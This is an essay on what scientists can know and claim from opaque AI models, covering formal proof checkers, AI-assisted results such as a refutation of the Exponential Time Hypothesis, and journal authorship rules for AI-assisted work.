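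Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to recognise four-colourable graphs and has never made a mistake in testing. If it classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as four-colourable, mathematicians have good evidence for the four-colour theorem but no proof. That evidence may be weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, no errors in 3,000 tests is compatible with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. If errors are independent, a network with that error rate has only a 16% chance of classifying all 1,834 cases correctly, and the theorem depends on every case being right.

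An opaque model is more useful if people can check its output. In the cap set problem, mathematicians look for large sets of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three points on a line. A language model helped find a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, when the previous record was 496. A short program can check this set almost instantly by taking each of the 130,816 pairs of points, working out the one point that would complete a line, and confirming that it isn't in the set.

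### Attaching a proof checker

Duede and Davey propose a similar arrangement for theorems. The opaque model must write its proof in a formal language, and a separate proof checker confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, from "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" and "12 is divisible by 4", the checker accepts "12 is even". People can understand this procedure completely even if the proof has a billion lines. Duede and Davey conclude that the checker therefore lets people know the theorem on purely rational grounds, although they understand neither the model nor the proof. If a model states a theorem without a proof, people can judge it only by the model's track record.

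Mathematicians were using proof checkers well before language models. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (López-Corona, 2026) cites Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 2008. Yu and Jia describe the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The original argument filled a few hundred pages, and the formal version expands to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. A person reading 1,000 steps an hour without a break would need at least decades to finish it.

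Yu and Jia worry that proof checkers are themselves too complicated to trust. In the early 2010s, a bug in the core of one checker, Coq, briefly allowed it to certify false theorems. Compilers and processors can also have faults, like the 1994 Pentium chip that made errors in division. People can reduce these risks by running the proof through a second checker, written by other programmers, on different hardware. Both checkers would then accept a false theorem only if unrelated faults in the two systems let it through.

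### What people still have to read

A more serious risk is that the computer has proved something other than the intended theorem. People don't need to read the formal proof, but they do need to read what it proves:

- *The statement.* "There is a number of colours that is enough for every map" is a substantial claim. "For every map, there is a number of colours that is enough" is trivial, because each region could have its own colour. In a formal language the two can differ only in the order of two symbols.
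- *The definitions.* In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A formula copied straight from a paper may therefore mean something else.
- *The assumptions.* Any conclusion at all follows from contradictory assumptions. A checker would accept the theorem that every even prime above 2 is a multiple of 7, because there are no such primes. Readers also have to look for added axioms and for gaps that the writer has marked to fill in later.

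This usually takes far less reading than the proof would, but it requires an expert. In computer science, for instance, a theorem about how fast an algorithm runs needs a formal definition of running time. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example of how awkward this is. One step in a well-known proof is that a computer can combine some simple operations quickly. An earlier post presenting the full proof left this step out because it is so obvious, yet formalising it in Lean is very complicated.

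Checking that a formal proof matches a written one is harder still. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, along with a version in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found places where the Lean code proves less than the paper. The code often imposes stricter conditions on the derivatives of functions, so the successful check doesn't cover every result as the paper states it. These differences don't by themselves put the theorem in doubt, because a weaker lemma may still be enough to prove the same final statement. In that case, only the paper's stronger lemma lacks a formal proof.

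Software can help with the comparison but can't yet do it alone. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to evaluate individual steps of written proofs, warns that a successful check is insufficient evidence unless the Lean statement matches the original claim. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a program that translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean while trying to preserve the argument. The program found real errors in arguments by both people and AI. But a person or a language model still has to judge whether each translation is faithful, and a language model is itself opaque.

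Many AI-generated proofs have no formal version. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five results about Banach spaces, a type of infinite-dimensional space, whose proofs came mainly from a language model. They checked the proofs by reading them, confirming that each cited theorem applied and that the result answered the original question. They also corrected minor mistakes and rewrote the arguments. They chose this field because they knew it well enough to do this work. Reading is slower than running a checker and can miss errors, but readers are more likely to understand why the result holds.

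### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 computer scientists received a major result that a computer had checked before most of them had read it. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem about formulas such as

(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or *z* or *w*)

The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as *n* grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was that every algorithm for the task needs exponentially many steps, at least about 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* above zero. Many other results about the difficulty of problems relied on it.

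OpenAI's model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Fortnow, gives its running time as

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *m* is the number of clauses, the bracketed parts of the formula, and the O's hide constants. The important part is the factor that multiplies *n* in the second exponent. If ETH were true, this factor could never fall below *c*. Ignoring the hidden constant and using logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100, 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when *n* is 2^1,000,000. It continues towards zero, so it eventually drops below any *c* that someone proposes.

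OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that was still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation the same day. Lean can check a proof, but a person has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended result. Szeider did this for OpenAI's weaker bound by 27 October, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and found that the statement was correct. That was enough for the refutation itself, but people still had to check the paper's stronger bound by reading the proof.

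Szeider also worked out that the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which the paper didn't state. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm is useless in practice. The Lean proof did not help determine how the algorithm behaves or where its advantage begins.

By 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up some speed to make the argument clearer. Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. He also explained that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to verify and study OpenAI's proof.

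Others soon began to modify the method. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimated that no algorithm of this type could beat the best existing ones on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables. It also showed that a variant refutes a related hypothesis, which neither company's paper had mentioned. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites their proof and the two original papers.

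Within about five weeks, people could explain the result in simpler terms, say when it would not be useful, and extend it. But they had help from AI. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions, though they say the main ideas were their own. People can use a model to learn about a proof and still understand it, but a clear exposition is no longer strong evidence that its author understands the proof. Questioning the author at a seminar would be a better test.

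ETH was also an unusually favourable case because it was famous and several leading experts dropped what they were doing to study the refutation. OpenAI released many other results that month. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. He expects people to understand them and write better versions, but says this will take time.

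### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that scientists keep track of the gap between verifying a finding and understanding it. They call a finding *verified* once it has passed an accepted check, such as replication or a formal proof. It is also *understood* if the community as a whole can explain and contest it and keeps the skills to do so. No one person has to grasp all of it, as long as the people involved do so between them. Even a mathematician who follows a proof line by line may learn that a theorem is true without learning why.

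They suggest four rules:

- *Labelling.* A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
- *Dependence.* An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands says so. Otherwise later papers could make the finding look better understood than it is.
- *Building understanding.* Explaining a verified result counts as research. Funders pay for it and universities give credit for it, as they would for O'Donnell's simpler proof.
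- *Priority.* This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people should value or decide.

An advantage of labels is that other people can test them. Colleagues can ask a researcher to explain a result, but they can't observe whether the researcher thought about it before asking a model. López-Corona's more specific tests are whether someone can reconstruct the decisive reasoning, find a serious error and trace its effects, and apply the argument to a similar case. The ETH papers suggest that labels should apply to individual claims, because on the first day the Lean proof covered a weaker bound than the paper did.

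Heidari and Mohseni assume for the sake of argument that AI is more accurate than people at scientific work, so they can't defend human understanding by pointing to AI's mistakes. The most pressing objection is that insisting on understanding could delay a cure and lead to deaths. They reply that doctors may use a treatment once trials show that it works, as they did with general anaesthesia for over a century, while researchers keep looking for the explanation. In an emergency, they would let a democratic process suspend the requirement of understanding for the research itself. They admit that explaining known results takes money away from finding new ones.

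Another objection is that scientists already rely on experts whose work they can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the expert understands the work and others can question her, whereas possibly nobody understands a result from AI. They respond similarly to the point that scientists have always lost skills, such as doing statistics by hand, arguing that those skills usually passed to other people, including the specialists who write the software. They contrast AI-generated proofs with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians came to accept partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program.

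AI systems' understanding might be enough if they counted as members of the community. Heidari and Mohseni leave open whether AI might one day qualify, but hold that a society can't contest or correct what only its machines understand. They also reject the idea that an AI with perfect knowledge of human values could choose the research questions. A correct election forecast can't replace the election, for example, because the result gets its authority from the voting.

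These replies are most persuasive to someone who already wants science to produce understanding. Heidari and Mohseni concede that reliability may be enough for knowledge, and a patient who needs a drug may care only about reliability. But they also make a practical argument that such a patient could accept, which is that a treatment that worked in past trials may fail in new circumstances, and people who know why it works are more likely to predict the failure.

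### Why most empirical claims have no proof checker

Duede and Davey end by asking whether scientists could attach similar checkers to opaque models outside mathematics. For most empirical claims they can't. A checker can verify a formal proof using only its text and the rules, but finding out whether a drug prevents strokes requires studying people who take it.

A proof about hyperbolic knots covers all of them, including knots that nobody has drawn. Observations cover only some cases, so a drug with a clean record in a trial may still cause rare reactions in other patients. A checker that rejects a proof can identify the line that fails, but if a second trial gives a different result, the first may have been wrong, or the patients or doses may have differed.

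Scientists also cannot settle the meaning of their terms by definition alone. A formal version of the asthma rule, for example, would still have contained the same hidden information about treatment.

Duede's second example, the aftershock network, is weaker than the knot theorem because its justification was empirical. He argues that the network led scientists to physical quantities that improved the existing theory, and that they could justify the new theory without relying on the network. But part of that justification was that the quantities predicted aftershocks well, and researchers had tested this on the same kind of earthquake data used for the network. A fault in those data could have misled them about both the network and the theory. Duede also says that geophysicists had not previously considered these quantities relevant, which overlooks the 2017 ranking.

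Independent checks also exist in empirical science, and Duede's argument applies wherever they are good enough. Chemists can synthesise a compound that a network suggests and measure whether it blocks an enzyme. If it does, the network's opacity doesn't matter for that result. But each new compound needs laboratory work and a drug needs years of trials, whereas a computer can check another proof quickly and at little expense. When a model produces millions of predictions, scientists can test only a few and have to trust the rest on the model's record.

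A program can confirm that the stresses calculated for a bridge follow from the stated loads and the equations of mechanics, regardless of who or what produced the design. Engineers still have to drill into the ground to test whether the soil is as firm as the design assumes, because the program can't check that.

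## Whether someone can author a result they cannot inspect

A scientist who publishes a finding from a black box can take credit for it as easily as any other author, but may struggle to answer questions about it. Some people conclude that nobody should claim authorship of a result they can't inspect. Whether that demand is reasonable depends on what "inspect" means.

### What an author might have to inspect

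Inspecting a result could mean seeing the model's internals, such as the weights of a network. In Creel's example, a patient reader can go through a network neuron by neuron and still not know why it classifies images correctly.

Inspecting a result could also mean understanding the reasons for the claim. The mathematicians can give every reason for the knot theorem because they proved it, even though nobody can follow the network that led them to the pattern.

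Authorship could also mean being able to answer for a claim, which involves taking questions about it, correcting the record if it is wrong and accepting blame for carelessness. A biologist can do this for a predicted protein structure by citing the predictor's test record, without knowing why the protein folds as it does.

Authorship can't always require seeing a model's internals, because that would stop the mathematicians from signing a theorem they had proved themselves. The serious disagreement is over whether an author must understand the reasons for a claim or only be able to answer for it.

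### Authorial warrant

In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues in detail that authors need authorial warrant, the ability to understand, justify and defend a claim, for every claim in their own part of a paper. On this strict view, authors without warrant are responsible in name only, though responsibility involves more than warrant.

The practical test is whether the contributor can reconstruct the reasoning behind the claim without treating a model's output as sufficient justification. Suppose a researcher relies on a language model's reading of the data to write that a treatment works better in younger patients. If a colleague asks why she believes this, she may be able to point to the relevant figures, explain why she compared those age groups and say what result would have changed her mind. If she can offer only the model's summary, she lacks justification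 for the claim, even if it is true.

Many uses of a model don't raise the problem. Mirończuk calls delegation *routine* when it doesn't ordinarily affect the substance of the author's judgement, as with formatting or correcting grammar, and *cognitive* when the author uses the output to decide which claims, sources, methods or interpretations should count. The same task can be either. If a model collects fifty references and the author reads each one and also searches elsewhere, the delegation is routine. It is cognitive if the author treats the fifty as the whole literature, because the model's selection then determines what counts as evidence.

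An author may delegate cognitive work, provided she checks the output in a way that suits the task. Code needs tests and a comparison with reference data, while an interpretation needs serious consideration of the alternatives. The author doesn't have to be capable of producing the result alone, so she can have warrant for a calculation she could never have carried out.

Mirończuk writes about language models in scholarship, and his test is ambiguous when applied to models that make predictions. The biologist with the predicted protein structure cites the prediction together with the predictor's record on thousands of other proteins. On a lenient reading she passes, because the record is separate evidence and Mirończuk lists tests and reference data among the suitable checks. Most careful work with machine learning would pass too. On a stricter reading she fails, because he also asks for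 access to the reasons on which the claim depends, and nobody can say why the network put each atom where it did. That reading would exclude nearly every prediction from a deep network that scientists report as a finding.

*Scientific slop*, an article about AI in genomics, leans towards the stricter reading. It warns that nobody may be able to reconstruct how an AI found a pattern in genetic data, and objects that "'The model found it' is not scientific justification." That objection is right, but the article then moves from saying that nobody can reconstruct the process to saying that nobody can reproduce it, which is a different claim. A laboratory can save a network and rerun it on the same data, and a geneticist can look for the pattern in new patients without knowing how the network found it.

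### Testing for warrant

Colleagues can't easily tell from a finished paper whether its author has warrant. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, ask readers to imagine two identical mathematics papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it. Readers used to presume that whoever signed such a paper had worked through the mathematics, but they can't presume this once they know that a machine could have written it. Hadari and Koberda point out that the presumption was never fully safe, because people also publish mechanical calculations they have barely thought about.

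Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, shows mathematically why a fixed text may not contain enough information for a related task, telling human writing from AI writing. Let *P*ₕ(*x*) be the probability that a human source produces the text *x*, and *P*ₐ(*x*) the probability that an AI source does. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

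½ Σ min{ *P*ₕ(*x*), *P*ₐ(*x*) }

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The sum measures how far the two sources overlap. If the overlap is 0.6, even a perfect detector is wrong 30% of the time. An examiner who can ask questions is in a better position, because she can choose ones that the two sources would answer differently.

The same reasoning suggests testing an author's understanding by changing an assumption and asking what follows. An author who understands a result and one who doesn't may submit equally good papers, but they will probably answer this question differently. Mirończuk also recommends live questioning without a model's help, though he notes that nobody has yet validated it as a test of warrant. Schnell adds that time pressure and verbal fluency affect how well people answer.

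### Relying on work one cannot check

An obvious objection to a strict condition is that human scientists rely on one another's work without being able to check it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) is the classic defence of this reliance. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reasons to believe that A does. B may never have looked into the matter, may lack the talent to do so, and may be unable to assess or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is still rational. For example, Hardwig himself believes that relativity is correct, although he struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the books that support it.

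Hardwig's main argument is that a rule against believing what one hasn't checked would have absurd consequences. Most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Checking an expert by asking other experts only adds more people to depend on. Hardwig holds that scientists and scholars depend on one another in the same way that laypeople depend on experts.

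A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists at CERN had discovered three years earlier, listed 5,154 authors, a significant number of whom were dead. When an experiment is this large, it is hard to say whether the collaboration knows the result although no single member does, or whether each member knows it second-hand.

Perhaps a physicist may rely on a network in the same way that she may rely on thousands of colleagues, but Hardwig's account complicates the comparison. He says that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. A person who defers to an expert only has reasons to trust that expert. If the expert is a network, it isn't obvious that anyone at the end of the chain has evidence for the claim.

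A defender of black boxes can answer, in line with Durán and Formanek's theory, that the chain ends with the people who tested the network. Their tests give the physicist a reason to believe the prediction, but if a colleague asks *why* it is true, nobody further along the chain can explain.

Hardwig's argument also concerns belief, and authorship requires more than belief. A patient can rationally believe a cardiologist's diagnosis without being qualified to sign it.

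### Levy on answering for a whole paper

The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) takes responsibility here to mean *answerability*, which is being in a position to assert a paper's conclusions and vouch for them as the product of reliable methods. He agrees that AI systems can't do this, but points out that many human authors can't either. A statistician who analyses the data for a medical trial may hardly understand the hypothesis. In much of the most important research, nobody grasps both the overall argument and how each part contributes to it, so nobody can answer for the whole.

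A journal might ask only that authors see to it that somebody investigates any doubts about the paper. Levy considers this too weak to define authorship, since a research coordinator who had no part in the science could do it just as well. He sees three ways forward:

- Journals could drop responsibility and grant authorship for any substantial intellectual contribution. Some AI systems might then already qualify.
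- They could require every author to vouch for the whole paper and give other contributors a lesser status. Many papers would then have no authors at all.
- They could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution. Most people who are authors now would still qualify, and AI systems would not.

Levy doesn't choose among these, though he calls the last the least disruptive. His argument refutes the requirement that an author answer for everything in a paper, because a journal that enforced it consistently would have to deny authorship to many humans as well as to machines. But it doesn't follow that a paper may contain a part nobody can answer for.

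One of Levy's examples does point in that direction. Some sciences use models that researchers have modified over so many years that nobody can now reconstruct how they developed. Levy says that no one can answer for such a model or for research based on it. Climate models can lose functional transparency in much this way. If climate scientists may sign papers that depend on these models, authorship can't require, even locally, a complete grasp of every part. The scientists can still answer for how they ran the model and how well it matches observations.

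### Colleagues, instruments and local responsibility

Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied to Levy that local responsibility is the correct reading of the existing rule. As Pär Segerdahl explains in a post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog, they hold authors responsible for the parts they have the insight and competence to judge. An author who suspects a fault elsewhere in the paper must also raise it and make sure somebody looks into it.

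*Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* similarly recommends that all authors remain accountable for their own contributions and that at least some of them ensure questions about any part of the paper get resolved. Others have proposed a guarantor, one researcher who takes full responsibility for the paper. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* questions whether anyone can do this without having taken part in all the work, but suggests that the central researchers can at least check on progress and learn how new collaborators work.

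Mirończuk applies Levy's local option to individual claims. This largely answers the objection from large collaborations, because the statistician needs warrant only for the statistics, not for the biology. It also shows how relying on an opaque model differs from relying on a colleague. A biologist who relies on the statistician can question someone who understands the statistics. University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* notes that scientists also have indirect ways of judging colleagues, so their trust isn't blind. A team that relies on a deep network has no equivalent of the statistician. One member can explain the tests and another the training data, but there may be nobody who can explain why the network gave a particular answer for a particular patient.

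Scientists also use instruments and software that they don't understand. Schnell gives the example of Maple, a program that does algebra. Maple may carry out a long calculation that a whole analysis depends on, while the mathematician chooses the problem, interprets the output and accepts responsibility for the claim. Schnell argues that contributing to a paper is different from being its author, and he applies this distinction to his own paper. He began it by questioning GPT-5.6 Pro, which proposed structures and drafted passages. He then corrected errors, rewrote most sections and took full responsibility for the paper.

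The comparison with instruments is only partly fair. A user of Maple can often check an answer by substituting it back into the equation, and the programmers know what procedure the software follows. By contrast, nobody knows what procedure a deep network follows, so an author can treat it as an instrument only under the conditions in which somebody has tested it.

### Whether an AI system could be the author

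AI research agents can plan a study, run the experiments or analyses, and write the paper with little supervision. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that an agent should not sign such a paper in place of a human who understands it poorly, because the agent can't be morally responsible for what it does.

Resnik and colleagues argue that someone is morally responsible for an action only if they caused it, had a relevant duty, and are a moral agent. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it, though the parent who failed to watch the child may be. A moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to act on them. Resnik and colleagues find insufficient evidence that current AI systems have the properties moral agency requires,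 such as consciousness, self-awareness and the capacity for guilt. They add that an author must consent to publication, which only an autonomous moral agent can do.

They acknowledge that this account of moral agency is controversial and that some philosophers require less. They also leave open that a future system might qualify. Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, similarly argues that copyright's rule that authors must be human stands in for capacities such as intention and control, so a machine that really had those capacities would give reason to reconsider the rule.

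Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, in their contribution to *How should the advent of large language models affect the practice* (2023), say AI should remain a tool however intelligent it becomes, because granting it personhood would have undesirable consequences. Their position concerns how people should treat machines, so no advance in AI could refute it. People who think the consequences would be good, or that a capable enough machine would deserve personhood anyway, have little reason to accept it.

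The strongest argument for crediting AI starts from a case where the agent does nearly everything. A scientist sets a goal, and two weeks later reads a finished draft, makes some revisions and submits it. The scientist may have contributed too little to qualify as an author, and the agent can't qualify. Naming the scientist would credit them with work they didn't do, and leaving out the agent would hide where the work came from.

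A talk abstract from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) describes a senior academic who supplies an idea, discusses it with a junior colleague, and edits the colleague's draft. Journals typically accept the senior academic as an author. If a language model replaces the junior colleague, the senior academic still does the same work. Hurshman et al. (2025) conclude that journals must either recognise this use of AI as legitimate or fundamentally revise their authorship criteria.

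BSPS's *Against Authorship* discusses the "invisible technicians" of early modern science, who contributed to research but weren't named as authors, partly because they lacked the social standing of a gentleman. Someone who thinks this was unjust may wonder whether excluding machines is also a prejudice about status.

Resnik and colleagues reply that if an agent has done too much, the remedy is to involve humans more from the start. Failing that, a scientist could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment, though they consider this less than ideal. They would even hold the scientist responsible if the agent fabricated data, which is harsher than how supervisors are usually treated when a student cheats. They argue that otherwise nobody would be responsible. This is a good reason to appoint someone to answer for the paper, but appointing them doesn't give them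 the understanding to do it well, and Mirończuk would call responsibility without that understanding nominal.

The question is difficult partly because authorship serves several functions. *What's the point of authors?* lists five, including allocating credit, helping readers judge credibility and supporting accountability. Nobody needs to separate these functions when one person has the idea, does the work and writes it up. They become separate when an AI agent does most of the work but can't answer for any of it. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, Schuklenk (2026) sees good reasons to think generative AI will force people to split authorship up.

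One way to do this is to keep a record of contributions separate from the list of authors. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that papers state which kinds of work AI did, such as suggesting hypotheses or analysing data, and name the human responsible for verifying each contribution. This would meet most of the case for crediting AI, since the strongest argument for doing so is that records should be honest. An AI system has no use for the other benefits of authorship, such as promotion and grants. The invisible technicians could have benefited from credit and, unlike current AI systems, could have answered for their work.

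### Four results and what their users can claim

The last of the four cases concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved it. According to Hadari and Koberda, the release contained about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. Hadari and Koberda observe that mathematicians could then give a public account of their grounds for accepting the theorem, though these grounds did not explain why the argument works.

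The table is for a careful user who has read the published tests or proofs but done no further experiments. *Y* stands for a reason the user would have to supply.

| Result | Claim the user can defend | Claim the user can't defend | Authorial warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock formula | "The formula ranks cells with an AUC of 0.86, and this cell scores 0.71 because it is 10 km from a rupture with 1 m of slip." | "This cell has a 71% chance of an aftershock", or "Aftershocks happen here because *Y*." | For the ranking, but not for a cause |
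| Predicted protein structure | "AlphaFold predicts this shape with confidence above 90. In one comparison, about 10% of amino acids with such scores were off by more than 2 ångströms." | "This binding pocket has exactly this shape", or "The protein folds this way because *Y*." | For the prediction and its error; for the structure, only on the lenient reading |
| Knot theorem | "The inequality holds for every hyperbolic knot because of this proof." | "The network detected the pattern because *Y*." | Yes, for anyone who can follow the proof |
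| Riemann hypothesis on the day of certification | "The hypothesis is true, because Lean accepted a proof of the standard statement." | "The hypothesis is true because *Y*", where *Y* is a mathematical idea. | For its truth, but not for an explanation |

Being able to read the model matters less here than one might expect. The aftershock formula is the only readable model of the four. Its user can trace every score to the inputs but still can't say what causes aftershocks. A mathematician can defend the knot theorem completely, even though it began with an opaque network.

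Hardwig's argument supports believing all four claims in the second column, even for people who couldn't follow the tests or proofs themselves. It would also allow a chemist to believe that a predicted protein structure is roughly right, but it gives her no grounds for signing a paper that presents the structure as established.

Under local responsibility, a chemist who uses the structure to design a drug answers for her own choices. She can tell a reviewer whether she checked the confidence scores around the binding pocket and whether she confirmed its shape by experiment. She would be to blame for writing that the pocket's shape was certain, but not if nobody can explain why the network placed a particular atom where it did.

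By Resnik and colleagues' argument, only humans can be authors in any of the four cases. The argument matters little for the aftershock formula, since nobody has proposed listing an equation as a co-author. It matters most for the Riemann hypothesis, where an AI system contributed to the proof. On their view, a human has to answer for that proof by responding to doubts and correcting any mistakes in the accompanying explanation, and the paper has to disclose what the AI did.

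### How far careful wording settles the dispute

Much of the disagreement goes away if authors claim only what they can defend. They need a sound test to claim that "the model predicts *X*, with this error on cases like these," and evidence for *Y* to claim that "*X* holds because *Y*." A biologist who makes only the first kind of claim can satisfy even the strict reading of Mirończuk's condition, because the reasons for her claim are the test results, which she can reconstruct.

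*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) compares three ways of using language models to do economic theory, and opens with a notice that its mathematical analysis is not verified and serves only to demonstrate the methods. Koren can defend the claim that a procedure produced certain output, and can report that one pair of models caught three of its own false claims, without asking readers to believe the theorems.

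But the same paper also shows how hard the wording is to maintain. A few pages later, Koren describes the output as including "a verified core" and "a genuine impossibility result", then stresses again that the results are unverified. Readers who quote only the description will come away with a stronger claim than Koren can support. Other writers will make the same mistake if someone writing about verification can make it.

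Even a modest claim needs justification. An author who reports an AUC of 0.86 has to understand how the researchers split the data, because data leakage may have inflated the figure.

Wording helps less with proofs. "The Riemann hypothesis is true" is the same sentence whether its author understands the proof or has only read that Lean accepted it. To tell readers which, the author has to add how they know, as Heidari and Mohseni's labels would require. Even then, people can disagree about what a paper is for. Some philosophers think a scientist may properly publish a main result without believing it or being able to justify it, because science as a whole benefits when people put forward ideas for others to test. Mirończuk's condition is stricter. More exact wording can't resolve this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what readers are entitled to expect from an author's signature.

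Changing how a claim is worded also cannot settle who deserves credit for an idea that came from a machine. Nor can it make a modest claim sufficient for work that needs a stronger one, such as designing a drug to fit the exact shape of a protein's binding pocket.

The method fails almost entirely when a signature authorises an action. An engineer can defend the claim that a network predicts, with a stated error, that a beam will carry its load. But the builder has to know whether to install the beam, and by signing the drawings the engineer tells the builder to go ahead, however careful the wording of the prediction in the report.

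## Rules on authorship, inventorship and professional sign-off

Medical journals' authorship rules don't require an author to understand why a result holds, and American courts have held that an inventor needn't understand why an invention works. Engineers face a stricter standard, since they may seal a drawing only if they directed the work behind it and can explain its main decisions. Journals have mostly responded to AI by requiring authors to disclose how they used it, but authors rarely do so.

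### Medical journals

The best-known definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE (2026) updated its recommendations in January and added a section on AI. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
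2. They drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

None of the criteria mentions understanding. The second comes closest, because it's hard to critically review something one can't follow, but it covers the paper, not the workings of a model the paper relies on. The fourth is a promise to act if somebody raises a doubt, and an author can keep it by finding a colleague who can investigate. Levy considered such a promise too weak to define authorship. ICMJE also expects authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part, and to trust the integrity of one another's contributions.

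A doctor who publishes a network's classifications of X-rays can therefore meet all four criteria without knowing why the network classified any image as it did. The fourth criterion covers only accuracy and integrity. If a reader doubts the accuracy figures, the doctor can have the network tested again, though she may never be able to explain why it flagged a particular patient.

ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors who use AI must say so in the cover letter and in the paper. If they used it to analyse data, they should describe this in the methods section. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

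PLOS, a non-profit publisher, revised its AI rules in 2026. PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* says the revision put the rules for authors, editors and reviewers in one place and clarified what they have to disclose. PLOS Medicine (2026) explained the changes to its authors in an editorial on 2 December. According to *PLOS Medicine AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, authors must disclose AI that generated or revised content or supported the research, but don't have to disclose help with spelling, grammar or clearer phrasing. They must name the tool, say how they used it and which parts of the work it affected, and describe how they checked its output.

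Describing the checks is a useful addition. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks users to disclose only which tool they used and for what purpose. A team that explains how it tested a model gives readers something to criticise, such as a test set from the same hospital as the training data. But the requirement to describe checks is still about verification, so a team can meet it with a sound external test without knowing why the model works.

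As of May 2026, PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* also required that, in text written with a language model, every statement of the study's hypotheses, interpretations, results and conclusions represent "the authors' own ideas". If this means that the authors must have thought of the ideas themselves, the rule concerns where ideas come from, which doesn't determine whether an author can defend them. A researcher may be unable to defend an idea she thought of, but able to defend one she took from a machine and checked thoroughly. If it means only that the authors must endorse the ideas, almost any author can comply.

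Other medical journals have similar rules. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* examined 97 journals whose guidelines mention AI. All 97 prohibited AI authorship and 96 required disclosure.

### Philosophy and mathematics

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* bases its much stricter policy on the value of understanding. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors*, published on 7 October 2026, describes philosophy as a discipline conducted by persons for persons, which aims to cultivate understanding "rather than merely the generation of truths". Authors must declare any use of AI in planning, researching or writing a paper, and take responsibility for all its content. The journal strongly discourages them from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, or to summarise other people's work. The more they do so,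 the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees.

An author may still ask a model for a preliminary reading list, and may sometimes use one to write code for a formal model. The editors call the policy precautionary and expect to change it as the discipline's views settle.

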